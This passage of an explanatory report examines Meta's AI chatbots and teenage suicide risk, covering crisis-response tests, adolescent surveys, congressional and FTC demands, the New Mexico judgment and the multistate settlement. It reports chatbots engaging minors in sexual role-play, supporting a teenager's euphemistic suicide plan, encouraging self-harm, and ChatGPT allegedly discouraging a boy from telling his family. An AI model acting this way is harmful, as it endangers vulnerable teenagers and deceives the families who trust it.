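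A worried parent would want direct answers to other questions. When researchers sent Meta's chatbot a message that disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, it responded directly in 90 of 100 attempts. Such answers typically point to a crisis line. In the other ten attempts, the chatbot refused or deflected, though a refusal can still mention a source of help.

These results fit the improvement that Common Sense Media saw in November, but they do not come from a repeat of its August tests. Cantor and colleagues sent single messages and did not report using teenagers' accounts, so they tested neither the long conversations in which chatbots had done worst nor the version of Meta AI that teenagers get. They also measured whether an answer was direct, which is only a rough guide to whether it was harmful. Meta's review with clinicians was not an independent retest either. No outsider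 appears to have published a repeat of the August tests on teenagers' accounts since Meta improved its crisis replies.

### How often real teenagers get harmful answers

Every test described so far used an invented teenager or none at all, which is typical of the field. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research for Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people by text message. Most of the studies it covered used single messages written by researchers, usually with adults in mind. None examined real conversations between young people and chatbots or followed young users to see whether they came to harm or got help.

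It is unclear whether these tests make chatbots look safer or more dangerous than they are. Testers who press a chatbot until it fails will find more failures than an ordinary user would. But tests built on single, explicit statements probably make chatbots look too safe, because adolescents often disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and over several conversations. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues describe, researchers posed as a teenage girl who used a euphemism for suicide, and 30% of the chatbots supported what she proposed.

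The review also questions the common practice of giving a chatbot credit for providing a helpline, because nobody has studied whether young people contact the helplines that chatbots suggest. In a study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none reported using a crisis line even though the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. A chatbot could therefore pass most of these tests and still leave a suicidal teenager without help.

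Surveys get closer than outside tests to teenagers' real experience. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents. Over 60% had used conversational chatbots. 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

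If those percentages refer to everyone surveyed, roughly a quarter of the chatbot users had been encouraged to harm themselves, which seems implausibly high. Some respondents may have counted a chatbot that sympathised or failed to object, and nobody can check without transcripts. The figures also cover chatbots in general, so they don't measure the rate for Meta AI. Meta could produce a better estimate from its own records.

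## What lawmakers, attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission demanded

Between April and September 2025, senators, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission pressed Meta about its chatbots. Most of them were reacting to The Wall Street Journal's role-play tests or to the leaked content standards, so the early demands were mainly about sexual conversations with children. Suicide became a prominent concern only in September. Meta could legally ignore some of these demands, but it had to answer the FTC and the attorney general of Texas.

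### Public letters

Meta faces no penalty for not answering a public letter. But a letter from an attorney general implies that a lawsuit may follow, and makes it harder for the company to argue later that it did not know about a problem.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta in April 2025 about the sexual role-play that The Wall Street Journal had just reported. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that September, Blackburn complained that they had received nothing worthwhile in reply, according to the transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

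In late May, 28 state attorneys general, led by South Carolina's, sent Meta a joint letter about the same reports. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025) summarises their complaints. The attorneys general said that chatbots with adult personas had engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were children, and that chatbots posing as children had done the same with adults. They also accused Meta of failing to warn parents after assuring them that Meta AI was "safe and appropriate for all ages".

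That is the earliest of these complaints about what Meta told parents, but it concerned a general warning about the product, which a company could provide in a notice on a help page. Telling parents that their teenager has mentioned suicide is a different duty, and it requires the company to monitor the teenager's conversations.

After the leak in August, a larger group of attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. The signatories came from 42 states and two territories, Quartz reported, and threatened to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) presents the letter, dated 25 August, as a response to chatbots' sexual conversations with children,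 and to Meta's internal rules in particular.

The letter was more a warning than a list of changes. The attorneys general told the companies that they profit from children's use of their products and therefore have "a legal obligation to them as consumers", according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. That wording suggests a basis in state consumer protection law. The attorneys general also argued that the companies are the first line of defence because they can see how children use their chatbots. The same argument could support software that looks for signs of suicide risk, but the attorneys general did not ask for alerts to parents.

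Self-harm was a smaller part of this campaign. South Carolina Attorney General Alan Wilson threatened companies whose chatbots "flirt with children, tell them to harm themselves, or undermine families" (*Attorney General Alan Wilson leads 44 AGs*, 2025).

On 19 August 2025, Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and nine other senators from both parties made more specific demands. They sent Zuckerberg eleven questions in a U.S. Senate letter (2025) and asked for answers by 1 September. They wanted Meta to commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children and to ending targeted advertising to under-18s. The senators also asked who had approved the original rules, what had changed in 2025, and how long Meta thought a minor should spend talking to a chatbot.

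In their ninth question, on self-harm, the senators asked whether Meta had a procedure for referring children to mental health support when its chatbots identified them as at risk, and what it was. Meta could have answered by describing the helplines that Meta AI gives to teenagers. None of the eleven questions concerned telling parents.

The senators overstated the evidence when they wrote that over 70% of teenagers already used generative AI chatbots. The Common Sense Media survey they cited had asked about AI companions, which it defined broadly and perhaps confusingly. This error matters little to their questions about Meta's rules, because those questions were based on a document that Meta had confirmed was genuine.

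### Senator Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who also signed the Schatz letter, had already committed to investigating Meta. On 15 August, the day after Reuters described the leaked standards, Hawley (2025) told Zuckerberg that the Senate subcommittee he chairs, on crime and counterterrorism, would examine whether the company's AI products enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harm to children, and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards.

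Hawley gave Meta until 19 September to produce:

- every draft and version of the leaked standards, and a list of the products they governed
- the instructions and technical specifications that Meta used to enforce the standards, including its methods for blocking romantic exchanges with minors and for handling users of unknown age
- safety reviews, incident logs and test reports that mentioned minors, sexual role-play, meetings in person, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation, along with anything senior leaders had received about these risks
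- drafts of what Meta had told users, advertisers, app stores, the FTC and Congress about child safety and the limits on medical advice
- records showing who had decided to change the standards, when and why.

Hawley also ordered Meta to preserve relevant records, including those on personal devices that staff used for work. Self-harm appears only once in these requests, as one of several subjects for the risk records, and he did not ask Meta to change the product. Dawn (2025) reported that Meta declined to comment on the letter.

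A chairman's letter is only a request unless a subpoena follows, even if it is worded as a command. Meta still faces more risk than it would from an ordinary public letter, because knowingly lying to a congressional investigation, or destroying records to obstruct one, can be a federal crime.

#### The hearing of 16 September

The subcommittee held its hearing on chatbots a month later. Hawley said at the start that he had asked Zuckerberg to attend or send a representative, but nobody from Meta came. Lawmakers said that representatives of other AI companies had also declined to appear, according to Dupré in *Safety Last*. Blackburn gave out her office telephone number, invited Zuckerberg to call, and raised the possibility of a subpoena.

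Three parents testified under oath. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had died after confiding in ChatGPT. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said her teenage son had begun to harm himself while using Character.AI and now needed constant monitoring in a residential treatment centre. All three had sued the companies involved, and none of their cases concerned a Meta chatbot.

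Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave the evidence against Meta, repeating the findings of the August tests. He said Meta AI had still been giving his researchers dangerous material on self-harm and eating disorders the night before, but he did not describe those exchanges. Asked which companies were worst, he named Meta and Character.AI.

The parents' accounts help explain why notifying parents became an issue. Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, yet for months she did not know what the chatbot was telling her son. Raine said Adam had told ChatGPT he wanted his family to find out and stop him, and that the chatbot had discouraged this. Garcia said Character.AI had no means to protect her son "or to notify an adult".

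Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked Garcia whether parents were entitled to know that a child was using a chatbot, and to find out if the conversations showed signs of danger. Garcia said yes.

Most of the witnesses' requests were more drastic. When Senator Katie Britt asked each witness to name the one change that would make a difference, nobody chose alerts. Doe wanted companies to prove their products safe before release, and Garcia wanted them to keep under-18s off chatbots altogether. Torney asked for reliable age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association asked for measures including frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human. Raine came closest to asking for alerts, calling parental controls "the very, very minimum", but he thought the main fault was how the chatbot talked to users of any age. He later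 told Klobuchar that a chatbot should not discuss suicide with a minor at all.

#### What happened after the hearing

Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley widened the investigation and requested documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In the letter to Meta, Hawley (2025) wrote that parental controls often appeared to be "either nonexistent or unworkable" and set a deadline of 17 October.

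Hawley's demands now centered on suicide and self-harm. He wanted Meta to identify every instance in which its chatbots had "recommended, encouraged, or failed to block" material about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or sexual grooming involving minors. He asked for all internal testing on child safety, every warning from outside researchers and Meta's response to it, and all past and present safeguards. He also wanted the number of users under 18 and the hours they spent on the service, with night-time use counted separately.

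Full answers would have been very informative because they would have included a count of dangerous conversations with real teenagers, which outside testers could not supply. But some of the questions fit Meta badly. For example, the request for user numbers under each of its "plan types" makes more sense for a chatbot sold by subscription. Hawley appears to have sent much the same questionnaire to all five companies.

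Neither Hawley nor Meta seems to have published what the company handed over. In a March 2026 letter, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained that Meta had not fully answered five other letters sent between April and September 2025, on subjects that included advertising aimed at teenagers and safety in its virtual-reality worlds. The three senators, all committee or subcommittee chairs, set a new deadline and attached a list of documents that whistleblowers had described to them, but did not threaten a subpoena. The five letters did not include the chatbot requests, so the complaint does not prove that Meta ignored those, but it shows that the company could give incomplete answers for almost a year with few consequences.

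### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced compulsory 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All three commissioners then in office approved the orders.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each recipient 45 days from delivery to answer 23 sets of questions and required a company official to swear to the answers. The FTC defined AI companions to include any generative AI program that can imitate human conversation, for instance by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment, so the order covers Meta AI as well as Meta's AI characters.

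The FTC asked each company what it had tested before releasing a chatbot and after every significant update, what standard the chatbot had to meet, and who had approved it. Companies had to list the safety measures they had considered and explain why they had rejected any of them. They also had to describe how they looked for harm after release, including whether they used automated detection, human reviewers or complaints.

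The questions about limits for minors covered age rules, how companies check or estimate age, and what they do when a user's messages suggest that the user is under 18. Each company also had to explain how it had decided whether to allow sexual conversations and provide figures on how often minors received sexual responses.

The FTC asked companies about informing parents, including what they had told the public about their chatbots' risks, intended audience and any parental controls. It also requested research on those controls and asked whether they were on by default and how many users in each age group had them switched on. These figures would help show how many teenagers a feature like Meta's alerts can reach.

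The order mentions suicide mainly in its definitions. The FTC counted automatic referrals to suicide prevention services among the safety measures that companies had to describe. It also asked for usage figures on minors that included any words or behaviour "that trigger review or intervention". Meta would have to disclose any system for detecting distress, but the FTC did not ask it to build one or to contact parents. A long final group of questions dealt with privacy, including what personal information companies draw from conversations, how long they keep it and who receives it.

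Commissioner Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, justified the study by citing reports of alarming conversations between chatbots and young users, and reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing companion chatbots without doing enough to protect the young. For the employee warnings, she cited The Wall Street Journal's April investigation of Meta. She had already encouraged a study and referred to speeches she had given in April and June, so the idea predates the August leak. She also stressed that AI has benefits and that the FTC wanted the industry to develop. Her colleague Mark Meador cited Adam Raine's death, according to The Washington Times (2025), and said that many older internet platforms at least offer parents controls.

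The order warns of penalties for failing to file a report or for filing a false one. A company that has not filed within 30 days of a notice of default owes a fine of several hundred dollars a day, which would be trivial for Meta. A court order to comply is a more serious threat, because Meta could be held in contempt for defying it.

The FTC encourages recipients to propose narrower searches, and it publishes confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The public may therefore learn what the seven companies do as a group without finding out what Meta answered.

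The FTC had not published the study by June 2026. That month, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that he expected a report "sometime next year". That would be fast, since he estimated that such studies usually take about five years. He hoped the findings would help legislators who had been relying on anecdotes and a few prominent cases.

Ferguson also said that he wanted to understand the market before suing companies in it. The study had not led to any enforcement against Meta when he spoke, and given his remarks, a case is unlikely before the report is published. On 30 September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported a newer inquiry into AI risks generally. Nothing so far connects that inquiry to the companion study or to teenagers' conversations with Meta's AI.

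The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit told businesses in *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* that the inquiry imposed no new rules but showed what regulators were focusing on. Among other precautions, the firm suggested monitoring conversations for emotional or psychological risk, especially with minors. Meta's detection system does roughly that, though the firm's advice was general and did not mention alerts to parents.

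### The Texas investigation

Texas was the only state in this group to use a formal investigative demand. On 18 August 2025, its attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a tool for building AI characters. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), his office accuses the platforms of potentially deceptive trade practices and of misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools.

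Paxton was concerned about characters that call themselves psychologists or therapists. Children might mistake them for qualified professionals when, he said, they were giving generic answers without medical oversight. He also suspected the companies of misleading users about privacy. According to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025), he warned that people's conversations were being "logged, tracked and exploited" to target advertising and develop algorithms.

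The marketing claim may be hard to prove against Meta. Neither Meta nor Character.AI advertises its chatbots as mental health tools, according to Engadget's *Texas AG to investigate Meta and Character.AI over 'misleading' mental health claims*. Users can create a therapist character, so a court might have to decide how far Meta is responsible for what the character claims to be. The privacy complaint depends less on that question, because Meta decides what happens to the data.

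SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Paxton sent both companies civil investigative demands to find out whether they had broken Texas consumer protection law, including by making fraudulent claims or concealing how they use data. A recipient can ask a court to narrow or cancel such a demand, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it if the recipient refuses to comply. Under Texas law, hiding or destroying records to avoid complying is a crime.

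The Texas demand and the FTC's orders were both binding, but the FTC was conducting a study, while Texas was investigating suspected violations and could use the answers to prepare a lawsuit. The Texas demand was therefore the more immediate legal danger for Meta, even though it covered a much narrower set of questions. It did not prove that Meta had done anything wrong, and it did not address whether a chatbot responds safely to a suicidal teenager.

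### Whether anyone asked for alerts

The table shows what each demand covered. "Informing parents" includes general warnings, information about parental controls, and alerts about a particular child.

| Demand in 2025 | Legally binding? | Sexual content | Self-harm | Privacy | Informing parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 attorneys general, May | No | Main subject | No | No | Yes, about the chatbot's risks |
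| Hawley's first letter, 15 August | Not without a subpoena | Main subject | Minor part | No | No |
| Texas investigation, 18 August | Yes | No | Only through mental health claims | Yes | No |
| Ten senators, 19 August | No | Yes | One question | Yes | No |
| 44 attorneys general, 25 August | No | Main subject | Minor part | No | No |
| FTC orders, 11 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about risks and controls |
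| Hawley's second letter, 18 September | Not without a subpoena | Yes | Yes | No | Only a complaint about weak controls |

None of these officials asked Meta to alert a parent when a teenager's conversation suggested a risk of suicide. Klobuchar came closest at the September hearing, five months before Meta first promised such alerts in February 2026. She raised the idea in a question to a bereaved mother whose case concerned another company, and Meta had sent no one to the hearing.

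OpenAI had already promised earlier that month to notify parents when ChatGPT detected that a teenager was in acute distress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post on teenage safety on the morning of the hearing, and Hawley cited it there as an example of a promise that nobody should trust.

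## What the court cases alleged, proved and ordered

By the time officials began writing to Meta about its chatbots in 2025, New Mexico and dozens of other states had been suing the company for more than a year over its treatment of children on Facebook and Instagram. Most of their evidence concerned addictive features and sexual predators, and chatbots came up late in the cases. But the New Mexico case made public what Meta's staff had written about chatbots and parental controls, and it ended with an order restricting how the chatbots talk to minors.

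### Why the states sued over deception and public nuisance

Anyone who sues a social media company in the US has to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal law bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. If a stranger sends a child a sexual message on Instagram, the stranger may be liable, but a claim that Meta should have removed the message will usually fail.

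Most disputes depend on where the company's alleged duty comes from. Section 230 blocks claims that a company should have taken down a user's post, because that duty comes from being a publisher. The duties not to mislead customers or design a product dangerously also apply to companies that publish nothing. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher and instead sued over how the company designed and maintained its products.

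**Consumer protection law** deals with what a business tells its customers. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act bans sellers from knowingly making false or misleading statements that tend to deceive people, and leaving out an important fact can also violate it. The state had to show that Meta had failed to describe the risks of its platforms accurately, but did not have to prove that Instagram had injured a particular child.

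**Public nuisance** is a much older claim, which courts developed for problems such as foul smells and blocked roads. Under common law, the rules judges build up through their decisions, it means unreasonably interfering with a right that belongs to the whole public. New Mexico also has a nuisance statute, which covers knowingly creating or maintaining, without lawful authority, anything that harms public health, safety, morals or welfare or interferes with public rights. The state's courts have applied nuisance law to a smoky junkyard and to a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater.

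The usual remedy for a nuisance is abatement, which means ending the harm and repairing its continuing effects. A judge can therefore order a company to change how it operates, whereas a penalty under consumer protection law punishes past conduct.

Section 230 fits chatbots such as Meta AI poorly because Meta's own model writes the replies, which makes it hard to argue that someone else supplied the words. The question is less clear for AI characters because a user may have written the persona, but Meta's model still writes what the character says. The New Mexico judge did not have to resolve this because his reasoning on Section 230 concerned the design of the platforms as a whole.

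### New Mexico v. Meta

The case began in 2023, when New Mexico investigators created a profile of a 13-year-old girl. Adults almost immediately sent it sexual material and solicitations, and Meta's safety systems caught none of it, according to *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026). The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta that December, accusing it of misleading the public about safety, enabling child sexual exploitation through its design choices and deliberately making its apps addictive.

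The court split the trial in two. A jury heard the consumer protection claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026, and the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May.

#### The chatbot documents

On 26 January, a week before the jury trial, internal Meta documents from the case became public. Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Staff also wrote in messages that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents to create a misleading picture.

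These messages are stronger evidence than the unnamed sources behind The Wall Street Journal's earlier account, because employees wrote them while the company was making its decisions. They are still second-hand on the most important point, since staff were reporting what Zuckerberg had decided. Meta's objection has some merit, as any plaintiff will choose the exhibits that help its case. But an incomplete selection can still be accurate, and the objection does not deny that Zuckerberg made the decision.

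If the staff were right, Meta had considered giving parents more control over the chatbots, and its chief executive, not the technology, was the obstacle. Their account does not show that anyone had proposed telling parents about suicidal conversations, since a parent can have a switch to turn a chatbot off without learning anything the teenager has said.

#### The March verdict

The jury found that Meta had violated the Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, which came to $375 million.

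According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jury's count is therefore an estimate of how many young people used the platform without proper warning, and many of them may have come to no harm. For comparison, Meta counted 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024.

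PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* described the verdict more broadly, reporting that jurors found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation. The jury heard a great deal about harm. Gioino reported, for instance, that Meta employees had estimated that encrypting Messenger by default would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. But the penalty is based on what Meta failed to tell young users, and the count does not separate chatbots from the rest of the platforms, so the verdict is not a finding that the chatbots were unsafe.

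Torrez then asked for sweeping changes to the platforms, including linking every minor's account to a guardian's. That would have removed one of the main limits on the July alerts, which reach only families that have agreed to supervision. Meta called the state's demands technically impractical and threatened to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from New Mexico.

#### The August nuisance ruling

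On 6 August, three weeks after the alerts began, Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They argued that a court could make the factory stop its emissions and repair the damage, but could not demolish it or make its owner treat unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid agreed, and treated psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

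Meta argued that its services were private and so did not interfere with a public right. The judge answered that the effects had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. An assistant principal testified that students constantly checked social media during lessons, and a psychiatrist described children sleeping in hospital corridors while waiting for psychiatric beds.

Biedscheid found that Meta was a significant contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. He accepted that poverty, violence and other social media companies also contributed. He also accepted that Snapchat was the main platform criminals used for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a victim's intimate images. Under the law he applied, Meta could be liable without being the sole cause.

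Much of the numerical evidence came from Zachary Ward, a health science expert who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. He also estimated that social media accounted for 22% of the cases in which a young person had at least one risk factor for suicide. Meta's experts countered that research had not definitively established that social media causes such harm, but Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive.

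Ward's figures are uncertain. He adjusted for other influences that the survey measured and drew on the wider medical literature, but unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more, and a single survey cannot fully separate this from social media making teenagers unhappy. The figures are even less useful for judging chatbots, because Ward estimated the effects of social media as a whole, using answers that students gave in the year Meta introduced its AI characters.

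The judge devoted one short paragraph of his findings of fact to chatbots. He found that harmful engagement extended to sexualised use of Meta's chatbots, citing Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. Levine had testified in May about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots in this way, and about the danger to minors. None of the judge's many findings about suicide concerned what a chatbot tells a suicidal teenager.

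Meta sends reports of suspected child exploitation to the authorities without having a person review them first. A New Mexico police commander testified that, as a result, officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports for the state, and that most of the reports were junk. Two months later, Meta promised that a person would check each conversation flagged for the parental alerts. The judgment does not connect the two decisions, but the testimony shows the problems that unreviewed reports can cause.

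#### What the judge ordered

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for reducing the harm, on top of the jury's $375 million. Of that $567 million, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening and assessment, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and running the programme. IAPP's *A view from DC* compared the fund to paying for an environmental cleanup and distinguished it from the jury's penalty for past misconduct.

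The state had sought far more, asking for $3.7 billion in May (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*) and a $953 million fund in June (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). The judge rejected a plan to fund services for 15 years because it would have charged Meta for treating harms that do not yet exist.

The order also changes how Meta must operate in New Mexico for the next five years. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones reported that it requires monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, restrictions on notifications, tighter controls on contact between adults and minors, better review of child abuse reports and safeguards for AI chatbots. In an interview for *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), Torrez said New Mexico had secured a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot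 interactions with minors.

That ban legally requires Meta to do something it had already promised after its content standards leaked. Meta could quietly rewrite its own internal rules, but it would need a court's permission to get out of the order. As Torrez describes it, though, the ban covers romantic and sexual conversations, so Meta could comply fully while its chatbot still gave poor answers about suicide.

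Its reach depends on Meta knowing who is a minor, but the judge refused to order age verification. KANW (2026) reported that he concluded a 1998 federal children's privacy law prevented him from making Meta ask children for personal data or track them passively, even to check their age. Torrez called this a misapplication of the law and planned to propose state legislation instead.

Section 230 also limited what the judge would order, though it had not stopped the case. According to News From The States, he repeatedly cited it and the First Amendment's protection of free speech when he turned down some of the state's requests. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reported that he refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms.

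Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). It has a serious argument under Section 230. Biedscheid acknowledged that he had found no comparable binding precedent, and he relied on other courts' decisions to allow claims over the design of Snapchat and TikTok. If a higher court rejected his reasoning on nuisance, the restrictions on chatbots could be overturned along with the rest of the order.

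### The Los Angeles addiction trial

On 25 March 2026, a day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. A young woman had sued the companies, saying that their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million in compensatory and punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

This was a personal injury claim, so her lawyers had to persuade the jury that the companies' conduct had harmed her in particular. The case was a test for many similar lawsuits. It concerned features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos, not chatbots.

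### The multistate settlement

The largest case against Meta also dated from 2023, when a coalition of states sued in federal court in California. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), the states' main allegations were that Meta had deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, used features that caused compulsive use among minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, the court largely refused to dismiss the states' complaint but narrowed its claims.

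A trial involving four of the states began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Calvert reports that the states sought about $200 billion in penalties as well as changes to the platforms. On 26 August the two sides announced a settlement, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). It took effect the next day.

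Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement ended the trial before the jury decided whether the states were right, but Meta's promises are enforceable in court.

#### How much Meta will pay

News reports gave different settlement totals because there were two deals. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion. New Mexico, which had its own judgment, was not part of the main agreement.

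Meta may end up paying much less, because only about $12 billion is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if its rivals accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. Calvert lists those rivals as TikTok and YouTube's owner, Google, while Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap. Meta has ten years to pay.

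#### What Meta must change

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main duties, which apply to users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram.

| Subject | What Meta must do | Exceptions and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours by default | A parent can lift the limit; it falls to one hour if rivals agree to similar terms |
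| Night-time use | Block access from midnight to 6am by default | A parent can lift the block; it expands to 10pm to 7am if rivals agree |
| Notifications | Silence them from 10pm to 7am and during school hours by default | A supervising parent can change the school-hours setting |
| Likes and reactions | Hide the numbers | A supervising parent can restore them |
| Cosmetic-procedure filters | Remove them for teenagers | None listed |
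| Recommendations | Offer a feed that is not personalised | The teenager chooses whether to use it |
| Reports of harmful content | Respond to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours | None listed |

Meta has accepted a measurable deadline for responding when a teenager reports a harmful post, but for the parental alerts it has published no target for how quickly a reviewer must look at a conversation that suggests a risk of suicide.

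Meta must also get better at telling children, teenagers and adults apart, and Bansal and Hendrix report that it has a year to meet set accuracy standards. Better age detection could extend the alerts to cover some teenagers whom Meta now mistakes for adults, even if the settlement does not mention the alerts.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. The states and Meta must agree on the auditor, who can examine Meta's systems, staff and raw data, and can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

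Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Even if the auditor examined the alerts, parents and the wider public might never learn how many dangerous conversations Meta's software had missed.

#### Whether the settlement covers Meta AI or self-harm alerts

None of the duties that California's attorney general lists is specifically about chatbots. The list also includes no requirement to notify parents when a teenager searches for suicide or self-harm material, or raises these subjects with Meta AI. Some of the broader duties could still affect the alerts:

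- Meta must maintain, review and improve its existing measures for protecting teenagers from harmful content. The search alerts might count as one of these, since Meta had introduced them six months earlier.
- It must provide better parental supervision tools. An alert could be one of those tools, but so could an easier way to set a time limit.
- It must not make false or misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta exaggerated how reliably it detects a suicidal teenager, a state could argue that it had broken this promise.

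The scope of these duties depends on how the agreement defines a safety measure, a supervision tool and the platforms it covers. California's summary gives no clear basis for calling either kind of alert an enforceable duty, so it is safer to treat both as voluntary under the settlement. The ban on deception would restrict what Meta can claim about the alerts but would not require Meta to send them.

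The time limits that keep teenagers off Instagram at two in the morning presumably also keep them from talking to Meta AI there. A teenager in distress at that hour might turn to WhatsApp, where a conversation with Meta AI would probably not trigger an alert, or to another company's chatbot.

Torrez called the settlement historic but criticised it for omitting the chatbot ban he had won in New Mexico and some of that state's protections against adults who target children in private messages. His point about chatbots is fair as a comparison of the two outcomes, but the states had sued in 2023 over compulsive use, deception and children's data, and settlements usually stay close to the original claims. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), which asked the court to approve the deal, defends its terms as directly addressing the alleged violations.

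Other critics objected that the settlement leaves too much to parents. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said that parents should not have to police their children's use and that companies should design safe products. The same objection applies to the parental alerts.

States may yet return to the subject. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Bansal and Hendrix report that, under the settlement, if Meta accepts stricter terms with one of the states, the others get the same terms within 30 days.

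### Lawsuits over other companies' chatbots

The cases closest to the subject of the alerts were against other companies. Megan Garcia, who later testified at Hawley's hearing, sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 over her son Sewell's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son Adam's death, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. States also sued OpenAI in October 2026.

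The Raine case concerns the situation that parental alerts are meant to address, and OpenAI promised parental notifications within days of the lawsuit. Neither the lawsuit nor the promise was binding on Meta, but Meta could see in them a possible source of liability and a competitor's response to it.

### What came before the alerts

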